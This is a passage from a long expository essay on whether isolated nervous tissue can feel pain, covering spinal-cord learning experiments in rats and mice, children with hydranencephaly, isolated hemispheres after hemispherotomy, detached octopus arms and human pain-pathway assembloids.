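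The laboratory also weakened that connection by delaying the shock. In one group, the shock began 100 milliseconds after the wire touched the water and ended 100 milliseconds after the wire left it, and these rats did not learn. Such a short delay should disrupt learning more than it would disrupt a purely mechanical effect of shock on the leg.

Together these results are good evidence that the rats learned something about where the leg was when the shock arrived. The change also seems to lie in the cord, not in a tired muscle or irritated nerve. Crown, Ferguson and colleagues argued for this directly in the second paper titled *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord* (2002), and drugs injected around the cord can block the learning. Grau and colleagues, in their 2024 review, place the necessary tissue in the lower lumbar and upper sacral segments, so a fairly short length of cord is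 enough.

### What the rats' cords learned

The rats might have learned because the start of the shock punished letting the leg fall, or because its end rewarded lifting the leg. To test this, the experimenters delayed only the start of the shock in one group and only its end in another. Only delaying the start disrupted learning. Grau and colleagues therefore say that "escape learning" is the wrong name for this, and they suspect that learning to escape may need a brain.

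They propose that the spinal cord learns to associate the shock with the leg's angle, which it detects through sensory signals from the leg. In the trained rat, the leg is always at about the same angle when the shock arrives, so that angle comes to trigger bending, much as a bell comes to trigger salivation. As the leg sinks towards that angle, the muscles contract and slow its fall. In the yoked rat, the leg may be up for one shock and down for the next, so no angle predicts the shock. If this is right, classical conditioning explains much of the learning, although the rat's own movement still determines when the shock comes.

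The learning is also narrow. Shock to this muscle bends the leg, and the experimenters could not use the same shock to train the rat to straighten it. They also could not train one movement with a variety of rewards or punishments. Skinner reserved the term "operant" for behaviour that no stimulus forces and that an experimenter can shape fairly freely. Grau and colleagues accept that the spinal rat's behaviour is not operant in this sense, but they call it instrumental because it depends on the relation between response and outcome.

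They compare it with a common experiment on intact rats, which prefer dark places. If a rat gets a shock each time it enters the dark half of a box, it soon stays out. On one popular account, the dark half comes to trigger fear, which keeps the rat away. In the spinal rat, leg angle takes the place of the dark half, and bending takes the place of fear. Two animals can therefore learn to avoid shock in much the same way even if only one is afraid. Learning to avoid a single leg position is thus weak evidence of feeling, although the comparison does not show that the spinal rat feels nothing.

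### Shock that the leg cannot control

To study the yoked rats' failure to learn without needing a partner for every rat, the laboratory wrote a program that gave 80-millisecond shocks at irregular intervals averaging two seconds. Six minutes of these shocks, about 180 in all, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. The effect was just as strong when the experimenters shocked one leg and tested the other, and shocks to the tail also produced it.

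The deficit spreads from one limb to another, so it is not a local problem in the shocked leg. When the experimenters cut a leg's main nerve before shocking that leg, the other leg could still learn. Numbing the cord with a local anaesthetic before the shocks also prevented the deficit.

Rats that had received the irregular shocks responded more readily when the experimenters pressed filaments against their paws. This suggests that the shocks did not impair learning by dulling the cord's response to later shocks and leaving too weak a signal to learn from. Continuous shock to the tail did dull the withdrawal reflex, but it caused no learning deficit and even protected the rats from the effects of irregular shock.

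Both learning and the deficit depend on the NMDA receptor, a protein on nerve cells that is also needed for much of the learning in the brain. It responds when a chemical signal arrives while the receiving cell is already strongly active, so it can detect that two things happened together. Grau and colleagues report that blocking these receptors in the cord before training prevents the rats from learning to hold up the leg. *Spinal Plasticity and Behavior* adds that the rats also need working NMDA receptors to maintain the learned response. When the experimenters blocked the receptors before the uncontrollable shocks, the rats learned normally the next day.

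The deficit is therefore probably a lasting change in how the cord works, produced by some of the same mechanisms as learning, not simply damage. Grau and colleagues suggest that the shocks may use up the cord's capacity for such change or start another process that keeps the cord in its present state.

Inflammation has a similar effect. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, inflames tissue when injected. Spinal rats injected with it in one hind paw still learned poorly with the opposite leg 24 hours later. Training with controllable shock can protect against the effects of both inflammation and uncontrollable shock, and can also reverse the deficit that uncontrollable shock causes. This protection depends on BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells change their connections.

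These effects may matter to patients whose cords are bruised rather than severed. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that uncontrollable stimulation impaired the recovery of walking for more than six weeks in rats with bruised cords. Harmful stimulation that a patient cannot feel may therefore still impair recovery, whether or not the cord itself feels anything.

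### The name "learned helplessness"

Steven Maier and Martin Seligman used the term "learned helplessness" for a finding in intact animals. After receiving shocks they could not escape, many animals failed to learn to escape later shocks when escape was possible. Maier and Seligman thought the animals had come to expect that nothing they did would help, and psychologists later used the effect as a model of depression.

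The comparison with the yoked rats is natural because both kinds of experiment compare animals that could control the shocks, animals that could not, and animals that received none. In both, those that could not control the shocks do worst later. In 1998, Grau and colleagues cautiously wrote of a "learned helplessness-like effect".

The name describes the result fairly, but it also suggests an explanation, because we normally call someone helpless who has tried and given up. The yoked rats showed no obvious sign of giving up, since their legs bent more often than the other rats' legs did. Capsaicin produced a similar deficit without any series of failed attempts. Regularly spaced shocks can also counter the deficit, even though the rat has no control over them. These findings fit a change in the cord's excitability better than an expectation of failure.

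If a severed cord can show the same pattern without expecting anything, the pattern alone is not enough to show that an intact animal has despaired. Researchers would also need other evidence, such as a loss of interest in food or company.

### The mouse study of 2024

For a long time nobody knew which nerve cells in the cord did the learning. Aya Takeoka's team at Neuro-Electronics Research Flanders, a research institute in Leuven, investigated this in mice and published the results in Science as *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024).

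The set-up again resembled Horridge's, with yoked partners and electrical stimulation whenever a trained mouse's dangling hind leg drooped too far. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Takeoka now works, the trained mice learned to keep their legs up within ten minutes, without any input from the brain. The yoked mice did not learn.

The next day the experimenters swapped the roles, so the mice that had controlled the stimulation no longer did, but they still held their legs up. Their cords had retained something overnight, and it interfered with learning the new arrangement. This memory lasted much longer than the one Willner found in headless cockroaches, and it means that a test for day-long memory can't separate a spinal animal from an intact one.

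The team then used six kinds of genetically altered mice, each with a different group of spinal nerve cells disabled. Two groups of cells mattered, both of them inhibitory:

- Cells in the dorsal horn that express a gene called Ptf1a were necessary for learning. They adjust which sensory signals get through, so that signals about the position of the limb stand out. Silencing them during the role swap had no effect.
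- Renshaw cells, which lie in the ventral horn near the motor neurons, were necessary for keeping what the cord had learned. When the experimenters silenced these cells on the second day, the legs behaved as if no training had taken place. When they stimulated the cells while repeating the original task, the legs reached the safe position 80 per cent faster.

VIB's *Wired to learn and remember* (2024) quotes Simon Lavaud, who ran the experiments, comparing the two groups of neurons to runners in a relay race. The result also supports part of Grau's account. In 2012 Grau and colleagues had suggested that the spinal cord detects control largely in the dorsal horn, where sensory signals arrive, and the mouse study found cells there that do something similar.

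In its summary, RIKEN describes the cord as associating "an unpleasant feeling" with the position of the leg. The team measured leg positions and found which cells the change depended on, but they did not measure feeling, and the paper's abstract refers only to protective withdrawal. Knowing the circuit does not rule out feeling, either.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have extended this work in isolated cords. Reviews still discuss learning in the cord, but they often mean something else by it. *Calpains at the Crossroads of Spinal Cord Physiology, Plasticity, and Pathology*, a 2025 review, gives H-reflex training as a leading example. The H-reflex is an electrical version of the stretch reflex, and people and animals can learn to strengthen or weaken it for a reward. Jonathan Wolpaw trained monkeys to do this for fruit juice, and the change remained after he cut their cords. The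 brain did the learning in those monkeys and the cord kept the result, whereas the cord did both in Grau's rats and Takeoka's mice.

### What nobody has shown in an isolated cord

Grau and colleagues' 2024 review adds walking to the list of abilities. Experimenters supported cats with severed cords over a moving treadmill every day, and after some weeks the cats' hind legs stepped again and adjusted to changes in speed. If the top of the paw hit something while the leg was swinging forward, the leg lifted. If an obstacle kept appearing at the same point, the leg lifted higher each time and kept lifting high for several steps after the obstacle was gone.

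The brain still helps keep spinal reflexes accurate. In young animals, the connections that aim the withdrawal reflex become more precise with use. Cutting the cord can undo this, so a limb sometimes moves towards a harmful stimulus.

| Ability | Shown in an isolated cord? |
|---|---|
| Linking two stimuli that come in a fixed order | Yes, in several species |
| Learning which leg position brings a shock | Yes, in rats and mice |
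| Keeping this learning for a day | Yes, in mice |
| Responding differently to regular and irregular shocks | Yes, in rats |
| Adjusting steps to speed and obstacles | Yes, in cats |
| Trading harm against food or another need | No |
| Linking events across a gap of half a second or more | No |
| Learning a response because it brings relief | No, and delaying the end of shock had no effect |
| Choosing between places | No |

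Some of the missing abilities are weaker evidence against feeling than others. An isolated lower cord cannot choose between places, but this has little to do with pain, since the cord has no eyes or nose and cannot carry the body anywhere. Grau and colleagues treat crying out and avoiding a place where something painful happened as measures of pain that depend on the brain. Place avoidance is a reasonable measure for an intact rat, but an isolated cord would fail the test even if it felt pain.

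Motivational trade-offs, in which an animal accepts some harm for a benefit and accepts less harm when the benefit shrinks, are more informative. Sherrington's dogs stopped scratching when he pricked a foot because two reflexes were competing for the same muscles, which is not a motivational trade-off. Nobody has found a benefit that a severed cord will work for, so nobody can yet test it for such trade-offs. The lack of any sign of reward is some evidence against sentience, though a creature could presumably suffer without being able to feel pleasure.

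The failure to learn across a delay is harder to interpret. A delay of a tenth of a second stopped Grau's rats from learning, but the leg had moved by then, so the delay also weakened the relation between the leg's angle and the shock. A better test would pair two separate stimuli with a gap between them, which psychologists call trace conditioning. Success would be surprising, because trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus in intact animals.

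Relief may be the most important item. Pain matters to us partly because we want it to stop, and an animal that learns to do something because it stops pain gives better evidence of feeling than one that merely pulls away. At least one direct test on the severed cord gave a negative result, since delaying the end of the shock did not affect learning. But the shocks lasted less than a tenth of a second, and relief from something so brief may not matter much. Lasting inflammation would make a fairer test. Experimenters could release a painkiller around the cord when the leg was in one position and salt water when it was in another, and see whether the leg came to spend more time in the first position. They would need to show that any change was not just the drug's direct effect on the muscles.

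### Allen on the functions of pain

Colin Allen, a philosopher who worked at the same university as Grau, used the spinal experiments to criticise common ideas about why animals feel pain. In *Animal Pain*, Allen (2004) points out that severed cords can pull away from harm and learn to avoid it, the two functions that people often suppose pain evolved to serve. If severed cords feel nothing, then neither function requires conscious pain, and an explanation of why pain evolved must identify a different one.

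Allen applies the same reasoning to attention. An intact animal that has met a cue many times without consequence is slow to learn that the cue now predicts a shock. It also learns less about a faint cue when a more noticeable one comes with it. Psychologists usually explain both effects by what the animal attends to. Since both also occur in severed cords, he concludes that this kind of attention does not need consciousness.

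Reflexes can also mislead in animals whose brains are still connected to the spinal cord. For up to ten minutes after a mild shock, a rat is slower to flick its tail away, which looks like pain relief, but it also cries out sooner and is more sensitive by other measures. After a stronger shock, both the tail flick and the crying decrease. The two cases would look alike if only the tail flick were timed, so Allen warns against judging how much pain an animal feels by any single response.

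He proposes looking for kinds of learning that go together with awareness in people. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, everyone could learn to blink at the tone, whether or not they had noticed the connection. When the tone ended half a second or a second before the puff, only some people learned, and they were exactly those who could later say how the tone and the puff were related in time. Rabbits can also learn across such a gap.

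This is an interesting lead, but it bears only indirectly on pain. The people who failed to connect the tone with the puff presumably still heard the tone and felt the puff, so an animal that cannot learn across a gap between events might still feel each shock as it comes. The experiment may identify a sign of awareness of how events are related in time. If so, success on such a task would be stronger evidence for consciousness than failure would be against it.

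Allen's argument also openly assumes that the cord is not conscious. He says in a note that, without some other reason to suspect consciousness, he will assume that the cord's learning is not a strong reason to believe in it. He also sets aside the possibility of a second consciousness below the cut. These assumptions are sensible for his purpose, but nobody can cite his conclusion as evidence that the cord feels nothing, because he assumed that from the start. Lewes could have accepted every experiment in the paper and argued in the opposite direction, from the cord's learning to the conclusion that it feels.

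Allen extends Lewes's dilemma to avoidance learning. If someone is confident that severed cords feel nothing, they need evidence other than avoidance learning to conclude that an animal with a brain feels pain.

### Does the cord think?

A separate dispute is whether the spinal cord takes part in cognition, meaning processes such as learning, memory and the combining of information. In 2009 Allen, Grau and Mary Meagher published a chapter on what spinal cords reveal about the lower bounds of cognition. The blog post *Refining "We need a MotC" 2* (2010) summarises the chapter as arguing that the cord can be classically conditioned, so if classical conditioning is a kind of cognition, some cognition happens outside the brain. The post adds that the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who are well known for denying that minds extend into notebooks and tools, do not object to the idea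 of cognition in the spinal cord.

The conclusion follows easily if we grant that classical conditioning is cognitive, but it tells us little about feeling, because "cognitive" describes what a process does. A process can store information about a shock and use it to guide a leg without being unpleasant.

Facchin, Viola and Zanin, in *Retiring the “Cinderella view”*, defend a bolder claim about the uninjured cord. They argue that brain and cord together make up a person's cognitive system, and they object to treating the cord as a cable that serves the brain. They imagine scientists studying a patch of cortex previously thought to be a mere reflex centre. The scientists find that it becomes active when people learn sequences of movements, and that damage to it impairs this learning. They would then count the patch as part of the cognitive system. Facchin and colleagues think the cord should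 be treated the same way, since its position outside the skull is not a good reason to exclude it.

In one study that imaged both the brain and the spinal cord, people learned a complicated sequence of button presses. Activity in the neck part of the cord changed as they got faster, and 81 per cent of the cord's activity showed no correlation with activity in the brain. In other studies, people judged whether a picture showed a left or a right body part. Uninjured people take longer when the pictured position would be awkward to reach, apparently because they imagine moving their own limb into it. People with spinal injuries often do not show this delay, although the task requires only sight and a spoken answer or an eye movement, none of which passes through the cord. Long immobility also changes the brain, so the missing cord activity may not be the reason the delay is absent.

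Facchin and colleagues explicitly make an exception for severe injury, so their thesis does not cover a cord that has lost its connection with the brain. They also avoid saying that the cord "is cognitive", because that might suggest that it is a thinker in its own right. They suspect that worries about this misunderstanding partly explain why Allen, Grau and Meagher did not propose the same thesis. In Facchin and colleagues' view, the cord contributes to one person's thinking, and an injury takes that contribution away. For there to be a hidden subject, the severed part would need to have experiences of its own.

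Facchin and colleagues' evidence about emotion is the most relevant to feeling. People with spinal injuries report less anxiety and less emotional experience on average than uninjured people, and the cord becomes active when uninjured people look at unpleasant pictures. This might mean that the cord helps produce emotion, or that emotions are weaker when fewer signals from the body reach the brain. They leave it to future experiments to determine how, and how much, the cord contributes.

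## Partial brains, detached arms and grown neural tissue, 2007 to 2026

Almost everyone thinks a person whose spinal cord is connected to a working brain can feel, but few people think a severed cord can. Yet a severed cord can protect a limb and learn which position brings a shock. To find out what makes the difference, we can look at nervous systems that have only some of the parts a severed cord lacks. Some children are born with a brainstem and almost no cortex, and surgery can leave a child with a living hemisphere cut off from the brainstem. A detached octopus arm still reacts to harm. In 2025, biologists grew human spinal tissue and connected it to thalamic and cortical tissue in a dish.

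### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, for instance through a stroke, and fluid fills their place in a normally shaped skull. Some cortex usually survives, often at the back of the head or along the midline. Doctors have routinely classed children with the condition as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that this classification is mistaken.

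In 2003 Merker joined an internet support group for the children's parents and carers. He read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that described how the children behaved. The next year he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and filmed four hours of video of their children, who were between ten months and five years old.

The children smiled and laughed, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. When a familiar adult played with them, their smiles could build into giggles and then great excitement. They responded differently to people they knew, and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Some kicked at trinkets hung in a frame to make a noise, or used switches to set off favourite toys, and looked pleased when they did. Merker presumes that they had learned the effects of their movements. If so, these children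 do things because they enjoy the result, whereas nobody has found a reward that can train a severed spinal cord.

Merker's explanation builds on the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated epilepsy by removing large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patient. By 1954 they could draw on 750 operations. Patients lost particular abilities, but removing the tissue never interrupted their consciousness. Stimulating the cortex sometimes set off a seizure by accident, but never one with the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a patient stares blankly for a few seconds and remembers nothing afterwards. Absence seizures appear in both hemispheres at the same instant, so Penfield and Jasper suspected a source between the hemispheres, in the upper brainstem.

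Merker also argues that a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the region just beneath the thalamus selects an animal's next act. An animal senses many things at once, has several needs and could make many different movements, but it has only one body. The system selects an act by combining information about where things are, what the animal needs and what it can do. In his view, this is why animals are conscious at all. The cortex evolved later and gave consciousness richer contents.

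On this theory, feeling depends on how the tissue is arranged, so a severed cord, which has no such centre, would feel nothing however many neurons it had. By the same standard, the decerebrate cats that snarled may have felt something, since they kept a midbrain, but the decerebrate rats that still reacted to formalin probably did not.

### Surviving cortex, or mere reflex?

The children's behaviour might come from whatever cortex they have left. Merker replies that this tissue is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus. He also points out that the children generally hear better than they see, although visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does. This is good evidence that they can respond to sounds without auditory cortex. It is weaker evidence that the surviving visual cortex does nothing, because the condition often damages the optic nerve too, which would impair sight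 even if the cortex worked. Neither point shows where the children's pleasure and distress come from. Surviving midline tissue can extend into the frontal lobe, and the cingulate cortex, which older models associate with the unpleasantness of pain, also lies along the midline.

A girl whom the neurologist Gamper filmed and described in 1926 provides clearer evidence. She could smile, although the autopsy found no nervous tissue above the level of her thalamus, and the thalamus itself did not work. This rules out the cortex as the source of her smile, but Merker saw much more than smiling in the five families.

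Someone could also accept that the brainstem produces all this behaviour but deny that any of it is felt, as Sherrington did with the cats. Merker's answer relies partly on absence seizures, which these children also have. One parent described a child during a seizure as "off talking with the angels", and parents can tell when the child is back. Merker thinks that if consciousness can lapse, it must have been there before. But parents see only that the child stops responding and then starts again, which could also happen in a system that never felt anything.

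The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, from creature consciousness, which is roughly being awake and responsive. In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, he published a letter from a grandmother who had raised a child with hydranencephaly to the age of four. She appreciated the distinction but thought he had ignored reality, because these children do more than lie in something like a coma. She was surely right about what the children do, but the distinction is still useful because people who agree about all of their behaviour can disagree about whether they feel.

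Adults are harder for Merker to explain, because massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually leaves them in a vegetative state, which suggests that the cortex is necessary after all. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. In that case, the children may do better because their brainstems developed without those signals. This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that we can explain what the children do without supposing that their brains reorganised.

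His evidence also has ordinary weaknesses. Parents who join a support group may not be typical and are inclined to see a response, and Merker does not report having anyone unaware of his theory score the videos. Even so, he shows that these children display many more signs of feeling than a severed cord does, and display them together. Aleman (2014) found that long survival is normal in hydranencephaly, so these children usually need care for years. A missing cortex is a poor reason to refuse pain relief to a child who cries during an invasive procedure, yet Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for it.

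### Islands of awareness

Cortex without a brainstem is the reverse case. Bayne, Seth and Massimini's *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) defined an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement.

People can remain conscious with very little sensation or movement. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord fail, and a patient may become completely paralysed and lose much sensation. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious throughout, but they could report this only because their nerves recovered. An island of awareness would never regain contact with the outside world, so nobody could ask it anything. The same would be true of any hidden subject in an isolated spinal cord.

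Bayne and colleagues consider three places where such an island might exist. One is a whole brain outside the body. Vrselja and colleagues had recently restored circulation and some cellular activity in pigs' brains up to four hours after death. They saw no brain-wide activity, but their preservative solution suppressed such activity. Another is neural tissue grown in a laboratory. The third is a hemisphere after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut a damaged hemisphere off from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient is conscious and can talk, but can report only what the connected side experiences.

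Whether the isolated side could be conscious depends on what the brainstem does for the cortex. If the brainstem only switches the cortex on, something else, such as electrical stimulation, might be able to do that instead. Bayne and colleagues compare this to a forest fire, which either lightning or a cigarette can start. But if activity below the cortex is itself part of consciousness, an isolated hemisphere cannot be conscious.

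The main theories of consciousness also disagree about the isolated hemisphere. Bayne and colleagues discuss only brains, but we can extend the theories to the cord:

| Theory | What consciousness requires | Isolated hemisphere | Severed cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-brainstem theory (Merker) | A midbrain centre that joins senses, needs and actions | No | No |
| Global workspace theory | Activity that spreads suddenly across frontal and parietal circuits, or their equivalents | Possible, if its circuits can still do this | No |
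| Higher-order theories | Representations of one's own mental states | Possible, if that system is active | Very unlikely |
| Integrated information theory | Parts that affect one another as a unified whole, to a degree written Φ | To some degree | To some degree |
| Externalist theories | Continuing exchange with the body and surroundings | No | Not ruled out |

The cord comes closest to meeting the criteria in the table's last two rows. It still exchanges signals with the legs, which an isolated hemisphere cannot do, but externalists usually treat such exchange as one requirement among others. Its neurons also certainly affect one another. But integrated information theory, as the table states it, concerns whether a system has experience, so a cord with a little integrated information might have a little experience without any of it being unpleasant.

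### Ten children after hemispherotomy

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked for signs of consciousness in isolated cortex using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They used recordings from ten children. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had one recording while awake in the year before surgery, at age 2 to 11, and another while awake between about seven months and three years after it.

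After surgery, large slow waves of under two cycles a second appeared over the isolated cortex. The team also measured how quickly the signal weakens at higher frequencies. If P is the power at frequency f, then roughly

log P = a + b log f

and the slope b is called the spectral exponent. It is negative, and becomes more negative when slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. In the isolated cortex it fell in all ten children. The team compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The isolated cortex had values between those of the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the opposite side of the same child's head looked awake.

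The connected hemisphere had also lost all contact with the other hemisphere, yet its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. This supports Merker insofar as human cortex seems to need the brainstem and thalamus to stay in a waking state. But it remains unclear whether they merely activate the cortex or are themselves part of consciousness.

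Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, but they acknowledge limits to the evidence. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report a dream, although in one large survey about 70 per cent of reports from the deepest stage were of no experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area that behaves differently. The match with sleep was imperfect too, because the isolated cortex had smaller, longer waves and no spindles, which are brief bursts that depend on the thalamus.

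Brain scans had suggested more strongly than EEG that the isolated hemisphere might be conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, reported organised activity in the isolated hemisphere but a lower level of consciousness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation. In the eight whose isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, it still had a default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Since it can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, its survival does little to weaken the EEG evidence.

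No comparable test exists for the cord. Researchers trust the spectral exponent because it changes when people go from reporting experiences to reporting none, and an isolated hemisphere is the same kind of tissue they studied in those people. Nobody has ever been able to report an experience in the cord, so researchers have had no reports against which to check a measure of cord activity.

### The octopus's arm

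Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and only sparse connections join them to the central brain. In 1963 Rowell found that when he pricked an amputated arm with a pin, the skin flinched and the arm moved away. When he touched the suckers, they grasped.

The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that each octopus arm is a cognitive system in its own right, since it stores standard movements, such as those for fetching food, and can carry them out largely by itself. Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, thinks we should at least consider that an octopus may have several selves, one for the brain and one for each arm. He favours a version in which the arms become separate subjects only in some circumstances, and brain and arm might share a single pain.

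Joe Gottlieb, who reviewed the question for Rethink Priorities, asks in turn whether an arm has a mind, whether that mind is conscious, and whether it has experiences that feel good or bad. He finds some evidence for the first and none for the other two. Carls-Diamante calls her own notion of cognition "relaxed", and an arm could coordinate touch with movement without feeling anything. Gottlieb knows of no sign that an arm has a global workspace, represents its own mental states or can learn to link events separated by a gap in time.

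He gives a probability of 0.025 to the claim that an octopus normally houses up to nine subjects whose welfare counts, and 0.035 to the claim that this happens only in rare conditions, such as when all the arms are cut off. These numbers depend partly on his rule of assuming one subject per animal until good evidence shows otherwise. This rule is sensible for an intact octopus, but less so for a detached arm, which is no longer part of the animal.

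Gottlieb also argues that withdrawal from harm is often unconscious, and cites paralysed people whose legs pull away and patients in a vegetative state who grimace or yell. The first example leaves open whether the isolated cord feels something the person can't report. The second is even weaker evidence, because about 15 per cent of vegetative patients can change their brain activity when asked, according to Bayne and colleagues, so some of those who grimace may well be in pain.

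The evidence of pain is much better in the whole octopus. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses, and they groomed the spot until she numbed it with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Pflüger's frogs also attended to an acid burn, so the grooming alone proves little. But the octopuses then preferred the chamber where they had received lidocaine to the one where they had received the acid. Nobody has shown that a severed cord can learn to seek relief. According to Gottlieb, Crook thinks the central brain processes the signals of harm, so the octopus may feel pain in its arm although the arm itself feels none.

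Whether a detached arm can feel anything depends on the theory of consciousness. On global workspace theory it probably feels nothing, since nobody has found a workspace in it. Integrated information theory makes feeling in a detached arm more plausible, and it treats attached and detached arms differently. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* explains that, on this theory, only a system in which integrated information reaches a local maximum is a subject, and its parts are not. An arm could therefore become a subject when someone cuts it off. Rowell's pinprick cannot test this implication, which is as hard to believe as the same result for a severed cord.

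### A human pain pathway in a dish

An organoid is a tiny ball of tissue that biologists grow from stem cells to resemble part of an organ. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford joins several organoids into what he calls an assembloid. In April 2025, his team reported in *Nature* an assembloid of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* (Goldman, 2025) describes how they made it.

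The team turned volunteers' skin cells into stem cells and used them to grow four kinds of organoid, each about two millimetres across with nearly a million cells. These represented the sensory nerve cells beside the spine, the dorsal horn region of the cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. The team lined up the organoids in that order, and after about 100 days they had fused into a strip about a centimetre long. Nerve cells in each organoid had formed working connections with those in the next.

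Waves of activity then began to travel along the strip, from the sensory organoid through the spinal and thalamic organoids to the cortical one. Capsaicin set off waves at once. The team also altered Nav1.7, a membrane channel in sensory nerve cells. Some mutations in this channel cause extreme pain in people, and others leave them unable to feel pain. A mutation that causes extreme pain made the waves more frequent. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory cells still fired in response to a pain-causing chemical, but coordinated waves no longer spread through the rest of the strip.

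A change that abolishes pain in people also abolished the coordinated waves, which makes the assembloid promising for testing painkillers. This does not show that the waves are painful, because Nav1.7 acts at the start of the pathway, and anything that stops a signal there will prevent pain, wherever in the nervous system the pain is felt.

Pașca denies that the assembloid feels pain, because it lacks the other brain regions that turn these signals into something unpleasant. This fits older models of pain, which assign its unpleasantness to regions outside the somatosensory cortex. Newer findings have made that less clear, so his reason is not conclusive. It also leaves open whether the tissue could have some neutral sensation. The Scientist quotes an outside expert, Bannister, who says that the assembloid cannot model the experience of pain and adds that it lacks the descending pathway from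 brain to cord. This is a real gap in the model, but the pathway mainly turns the signal up or down, so its absence is a weaker reason to deny feeling than the absence of most of the brain.

Other theories support the same conclusion for different reasons. The assembloid feels nothing on Merker's theory because it has no midbrain, and on global workspace theory because it lacks a long-distance network to spread signals widely. On integrated information theory, it might have a very small amount of experience, though again not necessarily an unpleasant one. This agreement is more reassuring than any single theory, but researchers developed most of these theories from human brains, so the theories could be wrong about tissue this unusual.

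### What ethicists and guideline bodies have said

*Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, a 2020 review, found that most scientists working with organoids were convinced that the tissue had not developed consciousness and could not. Some disagreed. Elan Ohayon, who directs a small laboratory in San Diego, had called for caution at a neuroscience meeting in 2019. In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research saw no biological evidence of consciousness or pain that would justify special oversight of neural organoids. But it told researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids matured or when laboratories joined several together, as Pașca's team later did.

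*'Consciousnessoids'* (2021) suggests building assembloids with the connections that global workspace theory requires, as a way to study consciousness. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (2023) argues that a model of a brain disorder becomes more useful as it comes closer to the system it imitates. Pașca presents it as an advantage that his assembloid, unlike an animal, does not feel pain. That advantage is harder to keep as the model improves, because a better model of chronic pain would include more of the regions that make pain unpleasant. According to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, organoids that combine several brain regions have already revived the debate about consciousness.

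Bayne and colleagues warn that comparing an organoid's activity with that of a human brain could mislead us, because the organoid might produce familiar patterns without any experience, or have experiences that come with unfamiliar patterns. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes looking at structure. He sees a realistic possibility of sentience once an organoid has, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking, or an artificial equivalent. Pașca's assembloid has neither a brainstem of this kind nor an equivalent. But Birch offers this as a sufficient condition for taking sentience seriously, so an organoid that doesn't meet it might still feel something if one of the cortical theories is right.

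## From the spinal cord to worms, insects and fish, 2004 to 2026

Organoids and detached arms are incomplete, so anyone who doubts that they feel can point to what is missing. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a complete animal with only 302 neurons. It finds food, retreats from harm and learns from experience, and some biologists take this as evidence that it feels. But a severed spinal cord can also withdraw a limb from harm and learn, and most people deny that it feels anything.

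In 2004 Allen used this comparison to question whether avoidance learning is a sign of pain. Shriver repeated Allen's warning in *Minding Mammals* (2006) and noted that sceptics use headless cockroaches in the same way. Later writers have extended the comparison to other behaviour, and some have claimed that fish and flies feel no pain.

### The argument in steps

Let M be a marker, such as learning to avoid a shock, and let A be an animal whose feelings are in dispute. The argument then runs:

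1. An isolated spinal cord feels nothing.
2. An isolated spinal cord shows M.
3. So M is not sufficient for feeling.
4. The only evidence that A feels anything is M, or markers like M.
5. So we lack good evidence that A feels anything.

This conclusion is about our evidence, and A might still feel pain. To conclude that A feels nothing, we would need another premise, such as that feeling requires something A lacks, or that we would have better evidence by now if A had feelings.

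Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, accept only the modest conclusion about fish. They collect responses that also occur in four groups they assume to be unfeeling: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from brains, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. Between them, these groups withdraw from harm, show apparent emotion, react differently when hungry or given painkillers, and learn simple associations and responses. Mason and Lavery call these responses "red herrings". They put more trust in working memory, more demanding kinds of learning, and tests in which an animal reports its own state. They aren't convinced that fish are sentient, but they treat fish as if they were, including the zebrafish in their own research.

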